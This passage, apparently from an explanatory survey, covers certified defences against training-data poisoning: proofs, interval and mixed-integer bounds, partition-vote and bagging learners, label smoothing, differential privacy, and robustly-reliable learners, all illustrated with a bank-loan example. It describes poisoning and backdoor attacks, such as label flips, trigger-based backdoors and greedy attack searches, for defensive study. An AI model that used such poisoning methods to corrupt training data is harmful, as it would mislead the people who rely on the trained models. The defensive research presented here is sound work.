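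The proof converts one of those problems, *vertex cover*, into a poisoning problem. In vertex cover, some dots are joined by lines, and the task is to choose as few dots as possible so that every line has a chosen dot on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues turn each dot into a negative training example with its own feature, and each line into a positive example with the features of its two dots and an extra feature shared by all the lines. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. If the attacker succeeds, the extra feature counts towards a negative classification for every line. A line can then be classified as positive only if the feature of at least one of its dots counts towards positive, which requires the attacker to change that dot's label. The smallest number of label changes therefore equals the smallest number of dots that covers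 every line.

As printed, this argument omits the constant that a linear classifier may add to its weighted sum. If every weight is 1 and the constant is −2, every dot scores −1, every line scores 1 and the target scores −1, so the attacker needs no changes. The theorem still holds, and the proof is easy to fix by adding positive examples whose features are all zero, in greater number than the attacker's budget. The constant then cannot be negative, and the rest of the argument works.

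The number in the theorem is how many changes are needed before *some* linear classifier fits every training label and gives x the attacker's label. This is not the flip distance of a particular learner, because most real learners tolerate a few training errors. If the training data contain 100 pairs of identical inputs with opposite labels, the number is at least 100, because no classifier can fit both labels in a pair. A real learner's prediction might still change after a single false label, so a lower bound on the number does not certify that prediction.

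To get a lower bound, Gupta and colleagues divide the training data into many small parts, find the exact minimum for each part with an optimization program, and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within every part. To get an upper bound, they add enough copies of x with the attacker's label to outweigh the whole training set, train a linear classifier, and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong. This count is an upper bound because changing those labels would let the classifier fit all the data, including x.

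They tested both bounds on 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples. On average, computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test input, and computing the lower bound took less than four. The gap between the bounds was usually very large. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training labels, while the average lower bound was above one label on only four of the data sets. For census data with 80,136 training records, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542. Even there, the lower bound was zero for most people, but it was above 500 for about 5% of them.

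Gupta and colleagues also changed the labels they had found and retrained, which shows how much the choice of learner matters. The retrained classifier gave x the attacker's label nearly every time on several data sets of short texts, but only 17% of the time on a set of handwritten digits. Their upper bound can also be far larger than the number of changes an attacker needs. On 6,920 sentences labelled by sentiment, the bound averaged 1,758 changes. An earlier method that uses knowledge of the victim's learner proposed only 67 on average, and those changed the prediction as intended 61% of the time. Most of the 1,758 are probably labels that linear classifiers get wrong anyway.

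### Bounding every parameter through training

Training a neural network updates its parameters after each batch, so changing one example can alter every later step. With the seed and the order of examples fixed, *Abstract Gradient Training* replaces each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could take under the permitted changes to the data.

Every interval starts with zero width. For each batch, the method computes the range of outputs the network could give for each example, and from that the range of each example's *gradient*, the direction and size of the adjustment it would produce in the parameters. The method then finds the lowest and highest average gradient an attacker could cause in the batch, and uses them to move the ends of each parameter's interval.

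A model might have a single parameter with the value 5 and a batch of four examples whose gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 6. If any one example may be missing, the average gradient ranges from 2 (without the 6) to 11/3 (without the 1). With a step size of 0.1, the parameter ends up between 5 − 0.37 = 4.63 and 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. In the next batch, the gradients are intervals too, because they depend on the parameter, whose exact value is no longer known.

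To handle replacements, the learner needs one change. It must *clip* each example's gradient to lie between −κ and κ, because a single arbitrary example could otherwise have an enormous gradient. With clipping, n replaced examples can shift the sum of the gradients by only a limited amount. The certificate applies to the learner with clipping, so a bank that trains without it would have to change its procedure.

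After the last batch, the method computes the range of scores the network could give each label for x. If the lowest score for the predicted label is above the highest score for every other label, the prediction is robust.

These intervals can never become narrower during training. The method subtracts the largest possible step from the bottom of a parameter's interval and the smallest possible step from the top, so each update adds to the width. Real training often narrows the range of possible values instead. Suppose the loss is θ², so the gradient is 2θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 0.8, so one update moves every starting value between −1 and 1 to a value between −0.8 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic, however, allows the gradient to be anywhere from −2 to 2, whatever θ is, and returns an interval from −1.2 to 1.2.

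The bounds are loose for two further reasons. The method chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose the same n examples for all of them. It also lets the attacker make n changes in every batch, although the budget is n for the whole training set. The certificate is still sound, but the bounds soon become useless in long training runs. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that meaningful guarantees often require large batches or few passes over the data, and that guarantees are weaker for wider and deeper networks.

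One experiment measured how much the intervals overstate the true range of each parameter. The learner fitted ten parameters to 128 points in two classes, and the attacker could change one label. There were only 128 possible changes, so the true ranges could be found by retraining on each. The table compares several ways to bound the parameters. All but the first treat the 14 training batches together as a single optimization problem.

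| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Quadratic relaxation | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Mixed-integer linear relaxation | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Exact mixed-integer problem | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The two intermediate relaxations allow fractional decisions, such as half-changing two labels when the budget is one. The exact method's intervals matched the true ranges, so interval arithmetic overstated the total width more than twentyfold. But interval arithmetic was about 1,500 times faster, and training with it usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. That speed allows much larger experiments, including one in which the learner adjusted only the last layer of an image classifier for eye scans, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing a newly added disease.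 The proved accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until about 600 scans per batch could have false labels.

On handwritten digits with false labels, interval arithmetic produced its certificates in seconds, while Levine and Feizi's voting learner took about 20 hours with 3,000 classifiers. The voting learner had the stronger guarantees at every budget tested. With interval arithmetic, the bank would get certificates faster and keep an ordinary learner, but the certified radii would be much smaller.

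### Training as a single optimization problem

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* develops the last row of the table into a method that is both sound and complete. The method expresses the attack, every step of training and the final prediction as one set of equations and inequalities. In a *mixed-integer* problem, some unknowns can be any number and others must be whole numbers. Each training example has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 if not, and these unknowns must add up to no more than n. Other unknowns represent the altered data, every parameter after every update, and whether each neuron is on or off.

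A general-purpose solver then looks for the values that do the most damage. For a single prediction, the damage can be 1 if the label of x changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the maximum is 0, the prediction is robust. If it is 1, the solution contains a training set that changes the label.

The solver keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, which it lowers as it rules out possibilities. When the damage from that attack equals the limit, the solver has found the exact maximum. If time runs out first, the limit is still a sound certificate, though it may overstate the maximum damage.

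The main obstacle is the size of the problem. Encoding a network's training takes a binary unknown for every neuron, for every example in a batch, at every update, so 100 neurons, batches of 100 and 1,000 updates require ten million unknowns. The published experiments used only models with a single linear layer and at most ten input features, trained on 80 to 320 examples. They measured damage across a whole training or test set, although the same equations can express an attack on one input.

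With 100 training points and an hour on eight processor threads, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five changed labels. For six or more, a gap remained between the best attack found and the upper limit. There are about 79 million ways to change up to five of 100 labels, and retraining such a small model that many times is a large but feasible job. The method itself includes a search that retrains on many candidates in parallel and can find the worst case for up to about four changed labels by trying every combination. So for label changes alone, its advantage over plain retraining is still modest.

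The advantage is clearer when the attacker can change numbers by any amount up to a limit, because it is impossible to retrain on all of the infinitely many possible training sets. On a diabetes progression data set, the solver found the worst possible attack by someone who could shift 50 of the 320 target values by up to 0.5 each. Earlier interval methods had a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, partly because one example has so much influence in a small training set.

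### Nearest neighbours and very wide networks

Some learners are simple enough for an exact answer without any solver. Take a nearest-neighbour learner with two labels and a fixed, odd number K of voters, and suppose that the attacker's budget is in removals and no two records are equally far from x. To reverse the vote, the other label needs (K + 1)/2 of the K nearest places. Let a be the number of records with the present label that are closer to x than the (K + 1)/2-th nearest record with the other label. At most (K − 1)/2 of those a records can remain if the vote is to change, and removing the rest is enough to change it. The flip distance is therefore exactly

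a − (K − 1)/2.

At the bank, K is 5. For the applicant whose 40 nearest records are all defaults and whose next three are repaid loans, a is 40 and the flip distance is 38. The calculation only requires sorting the records by distance, even if there are a million.

This count is not enough if the learner chooses K from the training data. The quick test in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, which checks every K the learner might choose, is sound but incomplete. A prediction can fail the test at K = 3 and still be robust if every training set that would reverse the vote at K = 3 also leads the learner to choose K = 5.

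For neural networks, an exact method exists for false labels, but it relies on an approximation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes this earlier method, which applies to *graph neural networks*, used for linked records such as people in a social network. The method replaces the network with a simpler model based on its *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. The kernel changes as a real network trains, but in the limit of infinitely wide layers it stays fixed, and the simpler model behaves exactly like the network.

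A fixed kernel makes it easier to certify against false labels because it depends on the inputs and not on their labels, so it is the same for every training set in Flipₙ(T). But actual networks have finite width, and the mixed-integer paper says that the guarantees may then be incomplete. This seems to understate the problem, because the certificate could also be wrong about the network if the network and the simpler model would give x different labels when trained on some admissible training set. A bank that used this method would need separate evidence that the two agree, and agreement on the original training set would not be enough.

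### When a method returns no certificate

If an incomplete method does not certify a prediction, the prediction may be fragile, or it may be robust and the method failed to prove it. Drews and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the final intervals overlap, the computer runs out of memory or an hour passes, but none of these outcomes shows that a harmful training set exists.

When a proof fails, the cause is sometimes easy to find. Antidote could certify very little on a data set of iris flowers when the learner used one level of splits. One side of the split contained equal numbers of two species, so adding or removing a single flower could decide the label of every input that landed there. Those predictions were fragile, so a better proof method could not have certified them. With a second level of splits, the learner could separate the two species and its predictions became more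 stable. The published rules also fail for input 5 among the thirteen points, but that prediction is robust, and tighter arithmetic would certify it.

A successful attack on the actual learner proves that the prediction is not robust to the number of changes used, so that number is an upper limit on the flip distance. If a method has certified a budget of *c* and the smallest known attack uses *a* changes, the flip distance is at least *c* + 1 and at most *a*. When *a* = *c* + 1, the flip distance is exactly *a*, even if neither the proof method nor the attack is exact in general. For example, removing points 7, 8, 9 and 10 changes the label of input 5, so a certificate at a budget of 3 would prove that its flip distance is 4.

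Finding a small attack can be difficult too. A common approach is a greedy search, which tries every single change, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that choosing 500 labels this way from 5,000 examples could mean training 2.5 million trees. Their attack, Timber, avoids much of that work by retraining only the part of the tree that a changed label affects. Timber is designed to lower a tree's overall accuracy. A greedy attack on one prediction is harder to guide because the first few changes may not affect the label. For input 5, no removal of one, two or three points changes the label, so a search that looks only at the label has no basis for its first three choices. It needs a finer measure, such as the white share at the leaf, and even then it may miss the smallest attack. A failed search does not change the upper limit, just as a failed proof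 does not change the certified radius.

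## Learners built to make the property provable

If the bank is willing to replace its learner, it can choose one that limits in advance the influence of any single training record. The proof then depends only on that limit and the votes or probabilities for each label, so the classifiers inside the learner can be as complicated as the bank likes.

### A vote among separate parts

Levine and Feizi's learner, which they call *deep partition aggregation*, has three steps:

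1. A hash function computes a number from each training example, and the remainder after dividing that number by k assigns the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The learner trains one classifier on each part, using no examples from the other parts.
3. Each classifier votes on the new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Suppose the bank divides its 10,000 records into 11 parts of about 909 each, and the classifiers vote eight to three to refuse an applicant. Inserting or deleting one record changes only one part. The other ten classifiers vote as before, because their data is the same and sorting and seeding make their training deterministic. At worst, the remaining classifier changes its vote, making the count seven to four. A second change could make it six to five, which is still a refusal. A third could make it five to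 six and reverse the decision, so the certified radius is 2.

The general proof is just as short. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and v₂ the number for some other label. After n insertions and deletions, at most n parts have changed, so the winner has at least v₁ − n votes and the other label has at most v₂ + n. The winner stays ahead if

v₁ − n > v₂ + n, or equivalently 2n < v₁ − v₂.

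If this holds for every other label, the prediction is robust at budget n. When the two sides are equal, the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. With ten classifiers and a vote of seven to three, two changes could produce a tie, so the radius is 2 if the rule favours the current label and 1 if it doesn't.

The proof requires that changing one record never moves another to a different part, but the records don't have to be independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this to extend the method to graphs, where the data might be people and the links between them. Each link or label goes into exactly one part, so changing it can affect only one vote.

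The certificate allows for an attacker who knows the hash function and puts three false records into three different parts. But one false record among 909 often won't change its classifier's vote, so the refusal may well remain after many more than two changes.

### How many parts to use

With k classifiers, no prediction can have a certified radius above k/2, because that many changes to the training data could flip half the votes, even if the vote was unanimous. Raising this limit requires splitting the data into more parts, which leaves less data for each classifier. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The median radius is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

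| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
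| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With the training data split into 3,000 parts, each digit classifier learned from only about 20 images and was wrong half the time. Their vote was still right for 93% of the test images, presumably because the wrong votes were spread over nine other digits. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, and the method tolerated far fewer changes to the training data for them.

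The median can make a larger number of parts look worse than it is. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* repeats the experiment on photographs and gives the certified accuracy at several budgets. At ten changes, it was 46.44% with 50 classifiers and 44.31% with 250. At 20 changes, it was 19.36% with 50 and 34.01% with 250. At 50 changes, it was still 13.55% with 250, whereas a vote among 50 classifiers can't certify anything beyond 25 changes. The right number of parts therefore depends on how many changes the bank wants to guard against, and the bank has to choose the number of parts before training.

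These results date from 2020 to 2022, when they were the best of their kind, and later methods have improved on them.

### Giving each record to several classifiers

The same 2022 paper introduced *finite aggregation*, which gets larger certificates by using each record more than once. It divides the training set into kd small parts and gives each part to d of the kd classifiers. Each classifier receives d parts, which is still one k-th of the data, so its accuracy should be about the same as before.

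With k = 11 and d = 4, the bank would have 44 small parts and 44 classifiers. Each classifier would still be trained on about 909 records. Each record would affect four classifiers, which is still one in eleven, so it is not obvious why this should help.

Sharing records among classifiers helps because the four classifiers that share a record may already disagree. Suppose the vote is 32 to 12 for refusal, the same proportions as eight to three. If an attacker could flip four votes with each change, three changes would make the result 20 to 24. But suppose at least one of the four classifiers sharing each small part already votes for "repaid". Each change can then flip at most three votes, and three changes at most nine. The worst result is 23 to 21, so the refusal stands and the certified radius is 3 instead of 2.

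The bank can check this because it knows how every classifier voted. For each small part, it works out how much of the winner's lead a change there could remove, then adds up the n largest amounts. In the plain vote, an attacker can choose a part whose classifier supports the winner, so every change may reduce the lead by two votes. With shared parts, he can't pick classifiers individually, because each part affects a fixed group of them. The resulting bound is never worse than assuming that every affected classifier switches from the winner to the runner-up.

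The gains were modest. On photographs, with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and accuracy without poisoning barely changed. With the same classifiers, the new way of counting gave 37.92% of the test images a larger radius than the old one, by 1.18 changes on average. The method required 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, each trained on as much data as before, so training took about 32 times as much computation. *Run-Off Election* also gets larger certificates, by holding the vote in two stages.

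### Voting over random samples

Jia and colleagues studied *bagging*, which trains each classifier on s records drawn at random with replacement. They proved that the most probable label comes with a certificate of robustness, whatever learner trains the individual classifiers.

Suppose an attacker replaces n of the m training records. A random sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − n/m)ˢ. Samples that avoid them are the same as before and lead to the same votes. In the worst case, every other sample used to favour the winning label and now favours the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up before the attack, the winner stays ahead as long as

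2(1 − (1 − n/m)ˢ) < p₁ − p₂.

Suppose the bank draws samples of 50 records from its 10,000, and 900 of 1,000 classifiers vote to refuse an applicant. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability of a refusal is at least 0.86, so p₁ − p₂ is at least 0.72. The condition then holds for up to 88 replaced records.

The certified radius is 251 for deletions alone and 109 for insertions alone. Deleting records removes the samples that contained them but doesn't give the attacker hostile samples to replace them, so the factor of 2 disappears for deletions. The radius of 88 also covers any mixture of changes, as long as a replacement counts as one change. Deep partition aggregation counts a replacement as two, so comparing published radii for the two methods requires care.

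Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve this certificate without knowing more about the individual classifiers. For any number of changes larger than the certificate covers, some learner with the same probabilities makes a prediction that an attacker could overturn or bring to a tie. A particular neural network may be much harder to attack than that learner.

In tests on handwritten digits, a vote of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on a sample of 100 images, had a certified accuracy of 91.1% when an attacker could change 100 of the 60,000 training images in any way. Larger samples made the vote more accurate on clean data but were more likely to include a poisoned image, so certified accuracy fell faster as the number of images the attacker could change increased. Choosing the number of parts involves the same tradeoff.

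The 2022 paper on finite aggregation argues that training on separate parts of the data usually works better than training on random samples. On photographs, deep partition aggregation certified over 46% of test images against ten changes to the training data and about 34% against 20, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison is a little unfair to bagging, which uses random samples, because its certificates also cover the same number of replacements. But each bagging certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as a service certifies new predictions for years.

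### Random changes to the labels

If the bank trusts its borrowers' details and worries only about false outcomes, it can add noise to the labels and leave the other data unchanged. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each training label with probability q, train on the result and predict a label for x. Their learner's final prediction is the more probable of the two labels over the random flips. This is a form of *randomized smoothing*, which researchers had previously used to protect classifiers against small changes to the input.

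If q is 0.4, a record labelled "repaid" has a 60% chance of keeping that label during training. If an attacker changes the label to "defaulted", the chance that training uses "repaid" falls to 40%, so the attack makes only a small difference to the labels used in training. With q = 0.1, the same change would reduce that chance from 90% to 10%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the difference by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is larger when two random sources are easier to tell apart. Each changed label adds (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), so n changed labels add n times as much. A general theorem about smoothing says that a label with probability p stays the more probable one if the total divergence is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore robust to n label changes if

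n ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With p = 0.99, this gives 19 label changes when q = 0.4 and none when q = 0.1. But more noise makes learning harder, so the bank can't expect p to stay at 0.99 as it raises q.

For most learners, finding p would mean training on many noisy copies of the data and estimating p from the results. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using least-squares linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the training labels. The noise doesn't affect the weights, so the noisy score is a sum of independent random terms, and the *Chernoff inequality* gives an upper bound on the probability that it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This requires no random sampling or retraining, so the certificate has no chance of error.

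The calculation gives a lower bound on p that may be well below the true value. Suppose a score depends equally on 100 labels, all of them "repaid", and q is 0.4. The input gets the label "repaid" if the noise leaves more than 50 of the labels unchanged. The Chernoff inequality puts the probability of this at 87% or more, while the true value is about 97%. The 87% bound certifies four label changes, and the true value would certify 13. Changing this prediction would take nearly 50 false labels. Both certificates fall short of that because the smoothing theorem has to hold for every learner and makes no use of the simple way this one adds up its labels.

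The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at telling dogs from fish, against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. Levine and Feizi soon developed a learner for label changes whose predictions on half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 changes, compared with 175 for the smoothed classifier.

They also tested the extreme case of voting, with one classifier per label, on 13,007 images of ones and sevens. The learner first sorts the images into two clusters without using the labels. Each labelled image then casts one vote on which cluster contains the ones. The learner classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those predictions were robust to 5,952 false labels, or 45.8% of the total. This works because clustering alone separates the two digits almost perfectly, so the labels are needed only to name the clusters.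 Few real tasks are likely to have classes that separate this cleanly without labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves certificates of this kind by applying a method for proving robustness in an existing learner to each classifier in the vote. Levine and Feizi assume that one false label can change any classifier's vote, whereas this method uses knowledge of how each classifier works. Suppose the bank can prove that each of the eight classifiers voting for refusal would need at least two false labels to change its vote. An attacker must change three of those votes, which takes at least six false labels, so the certified radius rises from 2 to 5.

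### Certificates from differential privacy

In the strictest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, where ε is a number the designer chooses. A small ε means single records have little influence.

The limit builds up with each further change. After n insertions and deletions, any label's probability can have changed by a factor of at most e^(nε). If the top label starts with probability p₁ and the runner-up with p₂, the top label ends with at least p₁e^(−nε) and the runner-up with at most p₂e^(nε). The top label is still ahead if

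p₁e^(−nε) > p₂e^(nε), or equivalently n < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 10.99, so the prediction is robust to ten changes. As with bagging, this guarantee applies to the most probable label.

With only two labels, the same assumption proves that the prediction withstands more changes. After ten changes, the formula allows the top label's probability to fall to 0.33 and the runner-up's to rise to 0.27, but these can't both happen because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The prediction stays the same as long as the runner-up's probability is below one half, or 0.1 × e^(0.1n) < 0.5, which holds for up to 16 changes.

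Neural networks rarely satisfy the strict form of differential privacy. The usual method clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total for each random batch. It provides weaker guarantees, for instance that a probability p becomes at most e^ε p + δ, where δ is a small allowance. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, showed how to turn several such guarantees into certificates for individual predictions. If ε and δ already account for all n changes together, the top label stands when

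e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) > e^ε p₂ + δ.

Liu and colleagues also proposed treating n changed records as a single record with a higher chance of selection. The changed records directly affect an update only if at least one of them is in its batch. If each record has a chance q of being in the batch, the chance that at least one of the n records is there is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which becomes the single record's chance of selection. This method gives a smaller total than adding up the effect of each change separately.

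This argument seems to have a gap, because two changed records in the same batch can push the gradient twice as far as one. If every batch contains the whole training set (q = 1), for example, the formula gives the same guarantee for a thousand changed records as for one, which can't be right. The error is probably smaller in the published experiments, where each batch had about 128 of 60,000 images. With 80 changed images, about 1.3% of batches would contain two or more of them, but a certificate has to cover all of the many batches used in training.

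The published results therefore need some caution. On small pictures of clothing, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 52.21% at 80 insertions or deletions, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods they tested. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a corrected version of Liu and colleagues' accounting. It also derives its own guarantee for training with noisy gradients, proves it tight for additions and removals, and reports better results than theirs. Part of the improvement comes from treating each combination of additions and removals separately, since two additions and three removals don't have the same effect as five of either.

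The same 2026 paper also certifies predictions when an attacker changes both the training data and the input, as in a backdoor attack. Its learners limit the influence of training records and add random noise to the input, and a single calculation combines the two protections. One version trains with noisy gradients, and another uses deep partition aggregation. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's change to the input stays within a stated distance, so it may not cover a large trigger.

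### What the bank gives up

These certificates apply only to the new learner. Suppose the bank's old neural network refused an applicant, and a vote among 11 classifiers also refuses her, with a certified radius of 2. Changing two records could not have reversed the vote, but changing one might still have reversed the old network's decision. The vote could also have disagreed with the network and approved her. To benefit from the certificates, the bank has to make its decisions with the new learner and accept whatever accuracy it has.

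The loss of accuracy can be small when the task is easy. In telling ones from sevens, the classifier with label noise was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one, though this means it made about six times as many mistakes.

Deep partition aggregation lost much of its accuracy on a harder task. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on about 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network gave the correct label 52.53% of the time, a vote among three networks 35.92%, and a vote among 16 only 18.29%. Yet even a unanimous vote among 16 networks can have a certified radius of at most 8, which means 8 changes to a training set of about 1.28 million photographs.

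The loss was much smaller on an easier version of the task, where a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100. There the single network scored 97.03% and the 16 networks 83.17%. In both versions the vote was more accurate than its individual networks, but not by enough to make up for their smaller shares of the training data. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples a single classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. If the bank's classifiers reach that accuracy with 500 records each, the bank can use about 20 of them. Testing this requires training only a few classifiers on small shares of the data, which takes much less computation than building several complete votes.

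Wang and Feizi made their networks narrower as the number of networks increased, because each had less to learn. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. Classifying 50,000 images took longer, at 119.4 seconds instead of 14.8, although larger batches reduced the difference. Methods that train every classifier on the full data can take far more computation. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained 1,000 networks on the entire training set for handwritten digits.

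Wang and Feizi also found that the vote resisted some attacks far larger than its certificates cover. With 32 poisoned training images, a backdoor attack triggered by a black square succeeded on 70.27% of test images against the single network and 22.51% against the vote among 16 networks, partly because one poisoned image is often too few to change a network's vote. With 384 poisoned images, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time against both. A single-pixel trigger was easier to resist. With 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeded 67.36% of the time against the single network and 0.35% against the vote.

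These attacks were simple: the attacker chose the poisoned images at random and did not adapt to the vote. An attacker who knew which images went to which network might do better by targeting just enough networks to change the result. The bank can reasonably hope that its vote will withstand more than the certified number of changes, but it would be relying on the kind of evidence that misled users of data sanitization.

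## What the guarantee leaves open

Poisoning cannot change the predictions of a learner that ignores its training data, but many of those predictions may be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* to distinguish a certificate that poisoning cannot change a prediction from their own guarantee that the predicted label is correct.

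### Guaranteeing the correct label

Balcan and colleagues designed a learner that returns a label together with a budget. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker replaced no more training examples than the budget allows and the true labelling rule belongs to a class of rules that the user named in advance.

For each possible label of x, the learner finds the rule in the class that gives x that label and makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. It returns the label whose best rule makes fewer mistakes. The budget is one less than the number of mistakes made by the best rule for the other label.

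This works because the true rule correctly labels every example the attacker didn't change. If the attacker changed at most b examples, the true rule makes at most b mistakes on the resulting data. So if every rule that labels x black makes more than b mistakes, the true rule must label x white.

In the earlier example of thirteen points on a line, suppose the true rule changes colour at most once. The best rule that labels input 5 white is "white up to 10, black above", which is wrong about 0 and 4. The best rule that labels it black is "white up to 3, black above", which is wrong about 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The learner therefore returns white with a budget of 4. No learner could guarantee more from the same data, because if five points may be false, "white up to 3, black above" could be the true rule.

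The guarantee depends heavily on the class of rules. The table shows what happens to input 5 when the true rule may change colour more often.

| Most colour changes in the true rule | Fewest mistakes if 5 is white | Fewest mistakes if 5 is black | False points the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no guarantee |

With three or more changes, the two labels fit the data equally well, so the learner has to abstain. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the guarantee is empty for very flexible classes, because the learner must abstain on x whenever two rules fit the training data perfectly and disagree about x, even if nobody has poisoned anything. A large neural network can usually fit its training data with either label on a new input,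 so the learner would abstain on almost every input.

Their remedy is to measure each rule's complexity. The user states a budget of false points, and the learner returns a label for the input x with two levels of complexity. The lower level is the complexity of the simplest rule that fits the data within the budget, and the higher is that of the simplest such rule that gives x a different label. For input 5 and a budget of two, the answer is "white, 1, 3" if complexity means the number of colour changes. White is then correct as long as the true rule changes colour fewer than three times.

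The user still has to judge whether a rule with three changes is plausible, but she can see where the answer depends on that judgment. Blum and Saless also allow complexity to depend on the input. One of their measures is higher when the boundary between labels runs closer to x, so a rule counts as very complicated if it predicts "defaulted" only in a tiny region around an applicant surrounded by repaid loans.

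In favourable cases the guarantee can cover most inputs. Balcan and colleagues consider linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. If an attacker controls a fraction η of the data, the share of inputs that keep a guarantee at that budget, whatever he does, is at least

1 − π√d(2η + ε),

where ε allows for sampling error and shrinks as the data grow. With 1% of the data poisoned, ε = 0.001 and nine features, this is just over 80%. With 100 features it is 34%, and from about 230 features the formula no longer guarantees anything.

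### Why certify invariance alone

The bank could hardly use the stronger guarantee, which assumes that the class contains a true rule. Of two borrowers with identical records, one may repay and the other default, and no rule based on the records is right about both. The assumption therefore fails even without an attacker. Balcan and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for this case, under which an attacker can cause a mistake only if every rule in the class with a low error rate makes the same mistake.

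Invariance requires no assumption about how the world produces labels. People also care about it for its own sake. For example, an applicant who suspects a broker of fraud wants to know whether the bank would have refused her without his records. The bank might have been wrong to refuse her with or without them, but that would be a complaint about its learner.

If a prediction is robust and the budget covers the attack, the learner gives the label it would have given on clean data. Any evidence that the learner can be trusted on clean data then applies to this prediction too. The bank can gather that evidence separately, for instance by checking predictions against the outcomes of past loans. But it should check the certified predictions as a group, since their accuracy may differ from the average for all predictions.

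A prediction can have the guarantee of Balcan and colleagues without being robust in the sense of Drews and colleagues. Balcan and colleagues call their guarantee substantially stronger than a certificate of invariance, and it does establish more about the label. In the first row of the table, their learner guarantees that input 5 is white if at most four points are false. If inputs 7 and 8 are relabeled black, however, the best rule that labels 5 white makes four mistakes and the best one that labels it black makes three, so the learner switches to black after only two changes.

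These answers do not contradict each other, because the second has a budget of 3 and four points are now false if "white up to 10" is the true rule. The correctness guarantee covers only clean training sets that some rule in the class fits perfectly, whereas robustness requires the same label for every admissible training set, so a bank that wants both properties has to prove both.

### One attack on many predictions

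Each certificate covers the prediction for only one applicant. To judge its decisions as a whole, the bank can use certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that its learner classifies correctly and that have a certificate at budget n. The predictions for these inputs stay correct for any admissible training set the attacker produces, so test accuracy after the attack is at least the certified accuracy.

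The true figure may be higher, even if the certificates come from an exact method. Per-input certificates assume the attacker uses his whole budget against each input separately, but if the bank trains only once, he has to choose a single poisoned training set for all of them.

Suppose the bank copies the outcome of the single nearest record, and it classifies three test applicants correctly. For each applicant, the five nearest records have the right outcome and the sixth has the wrong one, and the applicants share none of these records. An attacker who can only delete records must delete all five of an applicant's nearest records to reverse that prediction. At a budget of 5, none of the three predictions is robust, so the certified accuracy is zero, even though five deletions can reverse only one of them.

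| Deletions allowed | Certified accuracy | Lowest accuracy an attack can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 to 9 | 0% | 67% |
| 10 to 14 | 0% | 33% |
| 15 or more | 0% | 0% |

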